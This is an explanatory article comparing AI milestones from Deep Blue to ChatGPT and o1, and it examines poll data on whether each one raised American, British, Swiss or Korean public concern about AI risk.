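# AI capability leaps that failed to raise public concern about risk

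## Which AI advances are compared, and what counts as public concern

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence for, such as playing chess or writing an essay. A capability leap is a publicly announced result or release in which an AI system does something earlier systems could not do, or did much worse. The arrival of two such leaps, ChatGPT and GPT-4, coincided with a clear rise in public worry about AI in 2023. Polls show no such rise after most of the others, including several that drew enormous audiences or high praise from experts.

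In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. IBM had a press room for 90 people, but *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) put the final number of accredited press at over 300. The news took up nearly the whole front page of London's *Independent*, according to *How Kasparov lost* (Keene, 1997). Kasparov told reporters, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid" (Weber, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, 1997). No known survey shows that the public came to share his fear.

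On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released a chat program called ChatGPT free on the web as a "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many of the company's employees missed it. Some who knew bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and worry about AI rose over the following year.

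Pollsters asked about AI far more often in 2023 than ever before, which may make public concern about the chatbot hard to compare with concern about the chess computer. This may partly explain why only the chatbot appears to have raised concern.

### The systems

The older systems each did one job. Deep Blue chose its moves by calculation, at a speed that IBM's *Deep Blue* gives as 200 million positions a second. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains that Watson, built for the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, ran hundreds of algorithms on every clue. Its confidence in an answer depended on how many of them had reached it, and it pressed the buzzer only when that confidence was high enough. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, relied on neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. DeepMind's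 *AlphaGo* describes two of them, one to pick the next move and one to estimate who was winning.

AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) presented it as the solution to a 50-year-old problem in biology. The claim had support from outside the company, since AlphaFold 2 had outperformed around 100 other teams in the field's biennial contest, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. The image generators of 2022, such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, turn a written description into a picture.

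The remaining systems work with language. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. When OpenAI (2020) opened its model GPT-3 to outsiders, it described the service as "text in, text out". The user types a prompt, and the model returns words that fit the pattern. For example, if the prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model will probably supply the missing French word.

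A chatbot like ChatGPT is a language model with further training in conversation. OpenAI had people write dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model, and further training made it more likely to give the sort of reply they had ranked higher. One of OpenAI's own examples shows the difference this can make. Someone asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. An earlier OpenAI model, trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation, replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. The language model underneath ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release made it famous.

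A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Given a hard math problem, it writes a long solution attempt, in which it may try a method, find a mistake and start again, before it states a result. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model that many people encountered.

Cicero is hard to categorize because it combined a language model with a planning program. It needed both to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain with one another before they move.

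| Date | System | What it did | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion in a six-game match | IBM only; the public could follow the games live on the web |
| February 2011 | Watson | Beat the two best-known *Jeopardy!* champions, with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600 | IBM only; millions watched on television |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world Go titles, by 4 games to 1 | DeepMind only |
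| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Produced text for almost any task in English from a prompt and a few examples | Applicants whom OpenAI approved |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Predicted the shapes of proteins far better than its rivals | DeepMind at first; scientists had predictions for nearly all known proteins by July 2022 |
| April to September 2022 | Image generators (DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion) | Made pictures from written descriptions | A small group at first, anyone by September |
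| November 2022 | Cicero | Negotiated and played Diplomacy at human level | No public product; 82 people played against it online |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answered questions and follow-up questions in conversation | Anyone who signed up, free |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Did better than ChatGPT's first model on a wide range of tasks | Paying ChatGPT subscribers, and developers on a waiting list |
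| September 2024 | o1 | Worked through intermediate steps, with better results in mathematics and coding | Paying ChatGPT subscribers and some developers |

Several of these advances reached the public in stages, so a single date doesn't describe their release well. GPT-3 had a waiting list for almost a year and a half before developers in supported countries could sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021). DALL·E 2 went first to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then to a thousand new people a week, then to over a million in a paid trial. OpenAI reported 1.5 million active users when it dropped the waiting list in September 2022 (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

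With Stable Diffusion, by contrast, people could download the model itself and run it on any suitable graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory (Stability AI, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*). Stability AI's *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* (2023) dates the release to 22 August 2022. Anyone looking for an effect on opinion has to decide whether to expect it from the announcement of a model or from the day ordinary people could use it.

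Meta (2022) announced Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, on 22 November, eight days before ChatGPT appeared. By Meta's count, Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. But no poll could now separate any worry it caused from worry about ChatGPT.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Awareness means having heard of something. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 60% of Americans said they had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, but that answer does not show whether they were concerned about them.

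Attention is what people watch, read, search for and click on, and it is mostly measured by counting those actions. IBM's live coverage of the 1997 match set a record for an internet event at the time, according to History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue*. DeepMind puts the audience for AlphaGo's match in Seoul at over 200 million. Many such figures deserve some suspicion because they come from companies that gained from the publicity. Schaeffer and Plaat report IBM's own estimate that the first Kasparov match, in 1996, brought it over $250 million of free favourable advertising. Even if accurate, the figures are a poor guide to fear. Google reported that during the AlphaGo match, American searches for the rules of Go rose sharply and sales of Go boards surged in Korea, which suggests that many people responded to the machine's win by wanting to learn the game.

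General concern is worry that AI will do harm of some kind, whether to jobs, privacy, safety or anything else. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has a standard question for it, which AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) summarises. In substance it runs:

> Does the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life make you feel excited, concerned, or equally excited and concerned?

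The question doesn't specify what respondents are concerned about. It also measures concern relative to excitement, so the "concerned" share can grow because people have become less excited, even if they are no more afraid.

Existential concern is much narrower. It is worry that AI could end humanity or permanently cripple it. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov gave Americans a list of nine possible threats, AI among them, and asked about each in roughly these terms:

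> How concerned are you that artificial intelligence will cause the end of the human race on Earth?

Someone who expects to lose a job to software may answer "concerned" to Pew and "not at all" to YouGov without contradiction. General and existential concern can together be called risk concern. Deep Blue clearly got attention, but the puzzle is only about risk concern.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can affect the results more than changes in opinion do. AI Impacts points to two American surveys. In 2017, half of the respondents to one agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and in 2018, respondents to the other ranked AI around last among 15 global risks. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. More likely, many people will agree with an alarming statement when a pollster reads it to them but otherwise give the matter little thought.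 A rise in concern should therefore count only if it appears in a trend question, one that pollsters ask in the same words at different dates.

For the earlier AI advances, "no recorded rise" in concern often means that no survey could have detected one, which is weaker evidence than a finding that opinion stayed flat. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys on AI cover a single moment, and counts two recurring YouGov polls among the few exceptions. The one on jobs began only in January 2021, after GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Of the 45 American surveys that AI Impacts lists up to January 2024, about three quarters date from 2023. Monmouth repeated in 2023 some questions it had first asked in 2015, but AlphaGo, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, the image generators and ChatGPT all came out between the two polls, so it is impossible to tell which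 of them, if any, caused a change in the answers.

Most of the evidence is also American, which limits the conclusions it can support, especially about AlphaGo. The match took place in South Korea, and tens of millions of people in China followed it on live streams. A survey of Americans would not show whether people in those countries became more afraid of AI that March.

### The candidate explanations

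Nine explanations are worth testing. Each would account for some of the quiet cases.

- People may have written the feat off as a narrow skill, as sceptics did with Deep Blue on the ground that chess is really complex mathematics, a reaction that PBS's *Watson wins* (2011) recalled when IBM's next champion came along.
- Journalists choose which aspect of an event to stress (its framing), and a story about a contest or a scientific triumph may give readers little reason to think of danger.
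- Where the benefit is obvious, as with a tool for medical research, it may crowd out thoughts of harm.
- Using a system oneself may unsettle a person in a way that watching it on television does not.
- The advance may have caused plenty of worry, but about something else, such as copyright or faked pictures, which a general question on AI picks up badly.
- A machine that talks fluently may lead people to credit it with thoughts and intentions, which psychologists call mind perception, and a machine that only moves chess pieces may not.
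- Perhaps people take fright only when an advance resembles a danger story, a plot they already know from films or earlier debates.
- After enough advances, each new one may simply move people less (novelty fatigue).
- Capability may never shift opinion by itself, so that worry has to wait for a harmful event or for a warning from someone the public believes.

ChatGPT was free, conversational and fluent all at once, so its case can't show which of these properties raised public concern. The advances that drew little concern are more useful because each had only some of them. GPT-3 wrote fluent English, but few people outside the software world could try it at the time. Stable Diffusion was open to anyone with the right graphics card, but it could not hold a conversation. Cicero conversed well enough to win allies, but only with 82 people.

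## What opinion polls recorded from 1987 to 2023

The longest comparison starts in 1987, ten years before Deep Blue's win. That year the American firm Cambridge Reports asked people what would happen to society if computer scientists managed to develop computers with artificial intelligence. The Monmouth University Polling Institute in New Jersey asked the same question in 2015 and January 2023.

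| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| About equal amounts of both | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| Don't know (for 1987, the remainder) | 12% | 4% | 3% |

Americans grew less hopeful over these years, but the share expecting more harm than good barely rose. If the remaining 12% in 1987 had no opinion, that share didn't rise at all among people who chose one of the three answers. It was 44% in 1987, 44% in 2015 and 43% in 2023.

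On this question, ChatGPT appears to have raised concern no more than Deep Blue did. Most Americans had heard of ChatGPT when Monmouth polled them in late January 2023, but they were no more pessimistic than in 2015. ChatGPT may not have frightened people yet, or the question may be too blunt to detect such fear. The lack of change between 1987 and 2015 is therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue and Watson worried people less than ChatGPT did.

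Answers to Monmouth's questions about daily life changed just as little. In 2015, 72% of respondents thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 73% in 2023. The share expecting harm to people's quality of life rose from 54% to 56%.

Answers changed much more on questions about machines killing people. Opposition to armed drones that choose their own targets rose from 54% to 63%. Monmouth also asked how worried people were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. Most of that increase was among the very worried, who went from 16% to 25%.

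News about AI might explain this, since the share of people who had heard "a lot" about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%. But in both years, people who had heard a lot were about as worried as people who had heard little. That comparison could easily miss any worry caused by news, because the two groups differ in other ways. According to Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), college graduates were more likely than others to have heard a lot and much less likely to worry about human survival (28%, against 54% of people with a high school education or less).

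### How much of a rise could be luck

Monmouth interviewed different people in 2015 and 2023, and two random samples of the same public will give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. The standard error measures the typical size of such an accident. For the difference between two polls it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people interviewed. In about 95 cases out of 100, chance moves the difference by less than 1.96 standard errors, and pollsters call that distance the margin of error.

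Monmouth interviewed 1,005 people in 2015 and 805 in 2023. The share worried that AI could threaten human existence rose from 44% to 55%. That is an increase of 11 points, with a 95% margin of error of 4.6 points, calculated from the two sample sizes and shares.

The simple formula understates a poll's margin of error because it assumes that everyone's answer counts equally. Pollsters give extra weight to groups they reached too few of, which makes the results more variable. Monmouth allowed for this in 2023 and published a margin of 5.7 points, where the simple formula gives 3.5. Its 805 interviews were about as informative as 300 from a perfect random sample. The published margin for 2015, 3.1 points, matches the simple formula, so it probably doesn't account for weighting.

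The margin of error on the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. With the published figures, that is √(5.7² + 3.1²), or 6.5 points. If weighting reduced the 2015 poll's precision as much as the 2023 poll's, the margin would be 7.7 points. The 11-point rise is larger than either margin, so existential worry almost certainly increased between 2015 and early 2023. Two polls are not enough to determine which of the advances in between, if any, was responsible.

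The share answering "more harm than good" fell by one point between Monmouth's two polls, but with a margin of error of 6.5 to 7.7 points, this flat result doesn't rule out a real rise of five or six points.

### The jump after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that in the first week of November 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38% on 12–18 December 2022. It had reached 52% by the first week of August 2023 and has stayed close to that level since.

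Pew changed the wording after the 2021 poll. That year's question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. From 2022 Pew dropped the explanation and asked only about artificial intelligence. Some people may then have pictured something more alarming than speech recognition, or something less alarming. The 2021 and 2022 results, which differ by one point, are therefore not strictly comparable.

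The 14-point rise that followed doesn't have this problem, and it is far too big to be due to chance. Pew puts the margin of error at 1.8 points for a poll of about 3,500 people, which would make it about 2.5 points for the difference between two such polls.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT's release alone did not frighten the public. Pew began its December interviews twelve days after the launch, and concern had hardly changed. It rose at some point in the next seven and a half months, while the chatbot spread, OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI. Pew did not measure concern during that period.

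AI Impacts lists two YouGov polls from this period on a narrower question, whether AI that generates text is good or bad for society. The share calling it bad was 36% in January 2023 and 34% in May, while the share calling it good rose from 13% to 19%. So while concern about AI in general was probably rising, people's opinion of text-generating AI like ChatGPT seems to have improved slightly. This fits better with worry about where AI was heading, or worry that came from the news, than with people becoming afraid of AI because they tried the chatbot and disliked it.

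### The years of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

Gallup has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. *Thanks to AI, more U.S. workers worry that technology threatens their jobs* (Adams, 2023) describes the share who worry as "pretty flat" until 2021. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, gives the earlier range as 13% to 17%. In 2023 the share was 22%, up seven points from 2021.

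This is probably the best evidence that GPT-3 did not change public opinion, because answers to the same question did change in 2023. Almost all of that change was among college-educated workers, of whom 20% were worried, up from 8%. The share among other workers stayed at about 24%. Gallup suggested that ChatGPT may be changing what people picture as automation, from robots in warehouses to programs that write text and computer code. GPT-3 could already do some of this in 2020, but few office workers had a chance to see it.

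Gallup's question is a limited measure of concern about AI because it covers technology of every kind and only the respondent's own job. A worker could have been terrified of AI in 2020 and still have felt that their job was safe. The question is an even worse measure of reactions to AlphaFold 2, which threatened hardly anyone's job outside a few laboratories. The pandemic also disrupted working life between 2019 and 2021, and may have hidden any small effect from other causes.

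Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, was polling more often than anyone else at the time. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes how he prepared a new survey every Monday, asking Americans how far they opposed or supported the development of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In 82 weeks of surveys up to April 2022, average support never dropped below 4, the neutral point. If he missed no weeks, he started in the autumn of 2020, shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2.

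The weekly averages rule out a collapse in support after AlphaFold 2, but not a modest decline. The last average was 4.48, with a margin of error from 4.12 to 4.83, so a small dip in any one week could not be distinguished from noise. Support is also an imperfect measure of worry, since people can want a technology and still fear it.

The two YouGov series that Our World in Data plots began slightly too late to show whether opinion shifted after each advance. In one of them, described in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), YouGov asks about 1,000 adults twice a year to choose a statement about robots, such as that they will be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans in the future, or that they never will. The first poll dates from 7 January 2021, when GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 were already out, so there is no earlier level to compare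 with.

YouGov polled on 30 June 2022, before most people could use an image generator, and next on 5 January 2023. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so either ChatGPT or image generators could explain a change in the January results. The answers also wouldn't show much about fear, because a person can believe that robots will outsmart us and look forward to it.

YouGov's other question, about how worried people are that their type of work could be automated within their lifetime, is closer to measuring concern about risk (Our World in Data, *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?*, 2026). But that series started a week later and has the same gap, so neither series can show whether GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 or the image generators changed anyone's mind.

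### Surveys on either side of the boom

A Swiss survey comes close to a proper before-and-after design. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be to use AI in seven kinds of decision and how much control humans should keep. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases.

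Unlike most pollsters, Baumann and colleagues also defined AI before asking anything, with examples such as Alexa and the systems in self-driving cars. The word probably brought different things to mind in 2023 than in 2021, perhaps a chatbot instead of a robot. Without a definition, poll answers can change because people are picturing a different technology, even if their opinion of the old one hasn't changed. The Swiss result is harder to explain this way. However, it concerns acceptance rather than worry, and someone may object to AI in a particular decision because they think it unfair or impersonal, without fearing it.

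The American evidence from the same period is more mixed. Jones and his colleague Steven Skiena, a computer scientist, asked people in March 2021 and April 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that people in 2023 believed more strongly that AGI was possible and objected more strongly to giving it human rights. They remained weakly in favour of building it, with no significant change since 2021.

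If ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced Americans that advanced AI was dangerous, fewer of them should have wanted it built by April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. Surprisingly, the surveys showed no clear decline, but the comparison is weak. Each sample had fewer than 500 people, so a difference has to exceed about six percentage points to stand out from chance. Google also closed its survey service in late 2022, so the researchers recruited the 2023 sample through a different company, Prolific. People who take surveys on Prolific may be fonder of technology than the people Google reached, which would hide a real decline.

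None of these surveys has data from the autumn of 2022, after the image generators came out but before ChatGPT did, so they measure the generative AI boom as one event. The same is true of other surveys from the period, such as that of Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), who polled Americans once in 2021 and twice in 2023.

### When nobody asked

Public concern about AI risk may seem not to have risen after Deep Blue and Watson only because nobody was measuring it. AI Impacts' list of American surveys begins in 2015, and no repeated question on the dangers of AI is known from 1996 to 1998 or from 2011.

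The one poll about Deep Blue itself came three years after the match, when the research company Marketing Evaluation/TvQ measured how familiar the public was with various personalities, human and mechanical. About half of the respondents recognised Deep Blue's name, about as many as recognised the actress Carmen Electra's, according to Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression*. No one seems to have asked the public whether the computer scared them.

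The closest pair of readings for each advance varies enormously in quality:

| Advance | Closest readings before and after | Result | What else could have affected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, Watson | Cambridge Reports 1987, Monmouth 2015: more harm than good | 39% to 42% | Everything else in 28 years |
| AlphaGo | Monmouth 2015 and 2023: more harm than good | 42% to 41% | All later advances up to ChatGPT |
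| GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 | Gallup 2017 to 2021: fear that one's job will become obsolete | Stayed within 13% to 17% | The pandemic |
| Image generators, Cicero | Pew November 2021 and December 2022: more concerned than excited | 37% to 38% | New wording; the first days of ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Pew December 2022 and August 2023: more concerned than excited | 38% to 52% | The open letters of 2023 |

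The polls rule out a large rise in concern that began with Deep Blue in 1997 and lasted until 2015, but they can't rule out one that faded sooner. Suppose the share of Americans expecting more harm than good had jumped from 39% to 53% in the summer of 1997, a rise as large as the one Pew recorded in 2023. If it had fallen back within a couple of years, Monmouth would still have found 42% in 2015. The evidence on Watson is only slightly better, because a scare in 2011 would have had four years to fade, which is enough time.

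The lack of polls about fear of computers in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is weak evidence that the American public was calm. Newspapers and broadcasters pay for many polls and tend to order questions about whatever seems to be worrying people. If millions of Americans had been afraid of computers, some editor would probably have commissioned a poll about it. But editors judge the public mood largely from other journalists' coverage. If reporters treated the match as a sports story, editors may never have thought to ask about fear, however common it was.

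The missing-data explanation is much weaker for the image generators. Pew polled before and after their release and found that the "concerned" share rose by one point, with samples large enough that a rise of more than about three points should have shown. The new wording could have hidden a larger rise by lowering the share about as much as the image generators raised it, but there is no particular reason to think it did.

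## Wins at games, from chess to Diplomacy, dismissed as narrow skill

The apparent calm after Deep Blue may just reflect missing polls. It may also be that people felt only a thinking machine could be dangerous, and then decided that winning at chess doesn't take thought.

Researchers call this the AI effect. When a computer can do a task, people stop seeing the task as a sign of intelligence. Henry Lieberman of MIT complained that his field loses credit for its successes this way, in an interview for *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a thesis on the legacy of the Kasparov match. Turning a scanned page into editable text was once a hard problem in AI. When software that could do it started coming free with every scanner, people no longer thought of it as AI. Lieberman compared this to a magic trick, which stops seeming like magic when you see how the magician does it.

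### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue's method, which programmers call minimax, was fairly easy to explain. A chess computer lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its answers to those, and so on. It can't follow most of these lines to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores each position it has reached. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the computer, and chooses the move whose worst outcome is best.

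Chess has too many possible positions for a computer to score them all. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, six for each side, means scoring roughly $35^{12}$ positions, or 3.4 billion billion. Deep Blue's often-quoted speed of 200 million positions a second applied to quiet positions. IBM measured an average of 126 million a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. At that speed, scoring every position 12 moves ahead would take about 850 years.

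Deep Blue got about that far in three minutes because it could ignore most of the positions. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that a second move would let the opponent take a knight for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first. In the best case, this shortcut (alpha-beta pruning) reduces $35^{12}$ positions to about $2 \times 35^6$, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could search in half a minute.

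The scores came from chess knowledge that people had put into the machine. Its chips could detect about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of the features' values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. For example, the team gave a rook a bonus for being on a column with no pawns in its way, and about half that bonus if a pawn blocked the column but might soon leave it by capturing an enemy pawn. According to IBM, the half bonus was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

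That second game shook Kasparov. He offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it as chess programs usually did, but Deep Blue continued its attack. He resigned, and later hinted that a person had helped the machine. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies how people relate to computers, contrasts the match with the one Kasparov had won the year before. In MIT News' *Here & There*, she says that "there is a greater public recognition that the computer played more like a person."

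Deep Blue could seem human to people watching it, while its builders could trace at least part of its play to a table of numbers. Schaeffer (2001) wrote in *A Gamut of Games* that Deep Blue considered 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two. Given that gap, it was natural to conclude that they were doing different things.

### What the experts made of it

In February 1996, a year before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match, an earlier version won one game against him but lost overall. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," said Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist who had once treated chess as a creative pursuit, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

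Hofstadter had believed that chess takes thought and that computers don't think. Once a computer could play superb chess, one of those beliefs had to be wrong, and he gave up the one about chess. But he said he would feel that it was "a terrible thing" if a computer ever produced music or literature of artistic quality.

The philosopher John Searle said that a machine beating people at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator beating them at sums. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in 1997 that no computer could understand a simple children's story. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, told people who feared machines that they didn't need to worry yet, and suggested that the next "arbitrary measure" might be a computer that could play Go.

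Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, agreed with many commentators that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, but he rejected their usual argument that it searched blindly through millions of moves without understanding any of them. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron doesn't understand chess either. People can't tell by introspection that their brains work differently, because they are unaware of most of what their brains do. A grandmaster may find a good move by comparing the board with 10,000 positions he has studied, and experience this as insight. If a computer did the same, we could watch it go through all 10,000 and would call it blind.

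Hofstadter said a computer can play chess without thinking deeply, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott later used the same comparison to argue that the computer does think, since a plane really flies even though it doesn't flap its wings.

McDermott nevertheless agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or chat about the game it had just won. This is a much better reason to dismiss Deep Blue than its use of blind search. Every computer program calculates, so an objection to calculation applies to any later system, whatever it can do, while the objection to narrowness should weaken as systems become more general.

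Neither argument shows that a machine is harmless, though. A program that could only find weaknesses in banks' security would be as narrow as Deep Blue, and people would have good reason to fear it. Dismissing a machine as unintelligent addresses only the fear that it will rival or replace us.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people redraw the line in this way. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. But people might do this because they feel threatened, so the experiments don't show that redrawing the line makes anyone less afraid.

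### Fame and alarm in 1997

Deep Blue was well enough known to have worried people. About half of those polled three years later recognised its name. According to Hoekenga, that put it level with Batman and just above Count Chocula, a breakfast cereal's cartoon vampire. IBM estimated that its publicity had produced over three billion "impressions", or times someone saw or heard about the machine.

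Much of the coverage was frightening. *Newsweek* billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand" and called Kasparov "the hope of humanity". The columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his article on the result "Be Afraid" and compared Deep Blue to an ape that has just straightened its back and made its first arrow. *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) studied coverage of both Kasparov matches and concluded that the press wrote mainly in a language of anxiety, often comparing the computers to monsters.

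IBM presented Deep Blue's match as a demonstration of how different people are from computers, and talked about using the technology for weather prediction and drug research. It also said publicly that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, found this outrageous at the time, since the machine's methods were classic AI.

McDermott remembered the coverage very differently from Bloomfield and Vurdubakis. In 2007, he told Hoekenga that after the match, "Everybody rushed to reassuring pieces" about how computers can't really think. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had written such reassurance for decades, complained that reporters gave him one paragraph in stories full of predictions about intelligent machines. Perhaps the alarm came mostly before and during the match, and the reassurance mostly after it. Nobody seems to have counted the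 articles of each kind, so it is hard to know which a typical reader saw.

The AI effect can explain public calm in 1997 only if readers found Searle and Minsky more convincing than Krauthammer, and they may have. But Deep Blue never played another match, and computers did not visibly start taking over anything else that people thought of as uniquely human. A reader who was scared in May therefore had little new reason to be scared by Christmas, whether or not they had heard the argument about blind search, so the calm is only weak evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

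### AlphaGo and learning by self-play

AlphaGo passed Saffo's next measure 20 years after he proposed it, and its win was harder to dismiss as calculation. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had written good rules for judging a position, as Deep Blue's team had for chess, so DeepMind had the program learn instead. It first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of games between strong human players. Then it played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winning side's moves more likely. Finally, it used positions from self-play games to learn to estimate which side was winning.

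AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used learned networks to decide where to look and to judge how good a position was. A programmer could not point to the rule behind a surprising move, because nobody had written one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version that played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

Lee told reporters after the 2016 match that he had never thought he would lose, according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). In *8 years later* (2024), Lee says that Go has so many possible positions that AlphaGo had to be "creative, not just calculative". Google, DeepMind's parent company, had a strong interest in publishing this on its blog, but Lee was the player AlphaGo beat, and his view is the opposite of what Hofstadter said about chess.

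Some researchers took the result as a warning. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reported during the match that experts saw a need to keep AI under human control, and that the field was moving faster than most people had thought. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, pointed out that DeepMind had got a huge improvement by combining two existing methods, learning from trial and error and searching through moves. She argued that general AI might therefore require fewer new discoveries than people had assumed.

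On this view it hardly matters that AlphaGo could only play Go, because the methods that produced it could be used for other things. The news reports included at least some of this argument. Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained that the coverage had a near-apocalyptic tone. But even the Future of Life Institute told readers that AI researchers didn't expect AlphaGo to lead to humanity's destruction any time soon, and that jobs were a more serious worry.

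On 18 March 2016, three days after the match ended, YouGov (2016) told 5,018 British adults that a Google program had beaten the world champion at Go, then asked whether they were more excited or afraid about the future of AI. The three answers drew 31%, 32% and 37%, so at most 37% were more afraid than excited.

Many people expressed worry in YouGov's poll after the AlphaGo match, but YouGov had not asked the same question beforehand, so the poll can't show whether the match made any difference. The wording may also have pushed people towards fear by mentioning a human defeat first. A British Science Association survey from about the same time, as described by the Future of Life Institute, found that 36% thought AI could destroy humanity and 60% expected it to lead to job losses. Many Britons were evidently willing to express worry about AI in 2016, whether or not the match contributed to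 it.

### The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea

South Koreans called the match the "AlphaGo shock". Lee (2021), a researcher at Gachon University, writes that the Korean public had previously known AI mostly as robot characters in science fiction films, and that AlphaGo's win probably made AI a national issue. Maeng (2018), in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, describes the interest that followed as huge and unprecedented.

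AlphaGo clearly caused some fear as well as interest. One Korean headline, quoted by Gizmodo, described the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence, and another said that AlphaGo's victory was spreading a phobia of it. According to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, a Korean commentator said that all the top professionals were in shock. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeats a remark by the Go correspondent of the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, who called the mood after one defeat "very gloomy" and said that many people had been drinking.

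*Us vs. Them* (Oh et al., 2017) provides the best evidence about ordinary people, based on interviews with 22 people about how they experienced the match. The participants talked about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being. They also dreaded that the program, which could only play Go, might one day come back to them as a threat to their existence.

Twenty-two interviews can show that some people felt this way but not how many. The researchers had set out to study fear of technology, which may have led interviewees to express more of it. No known Korean survey asked the same question about AI before and after the match, so there is no Korean figure to compare with Pew's rise from 38% to 52%.

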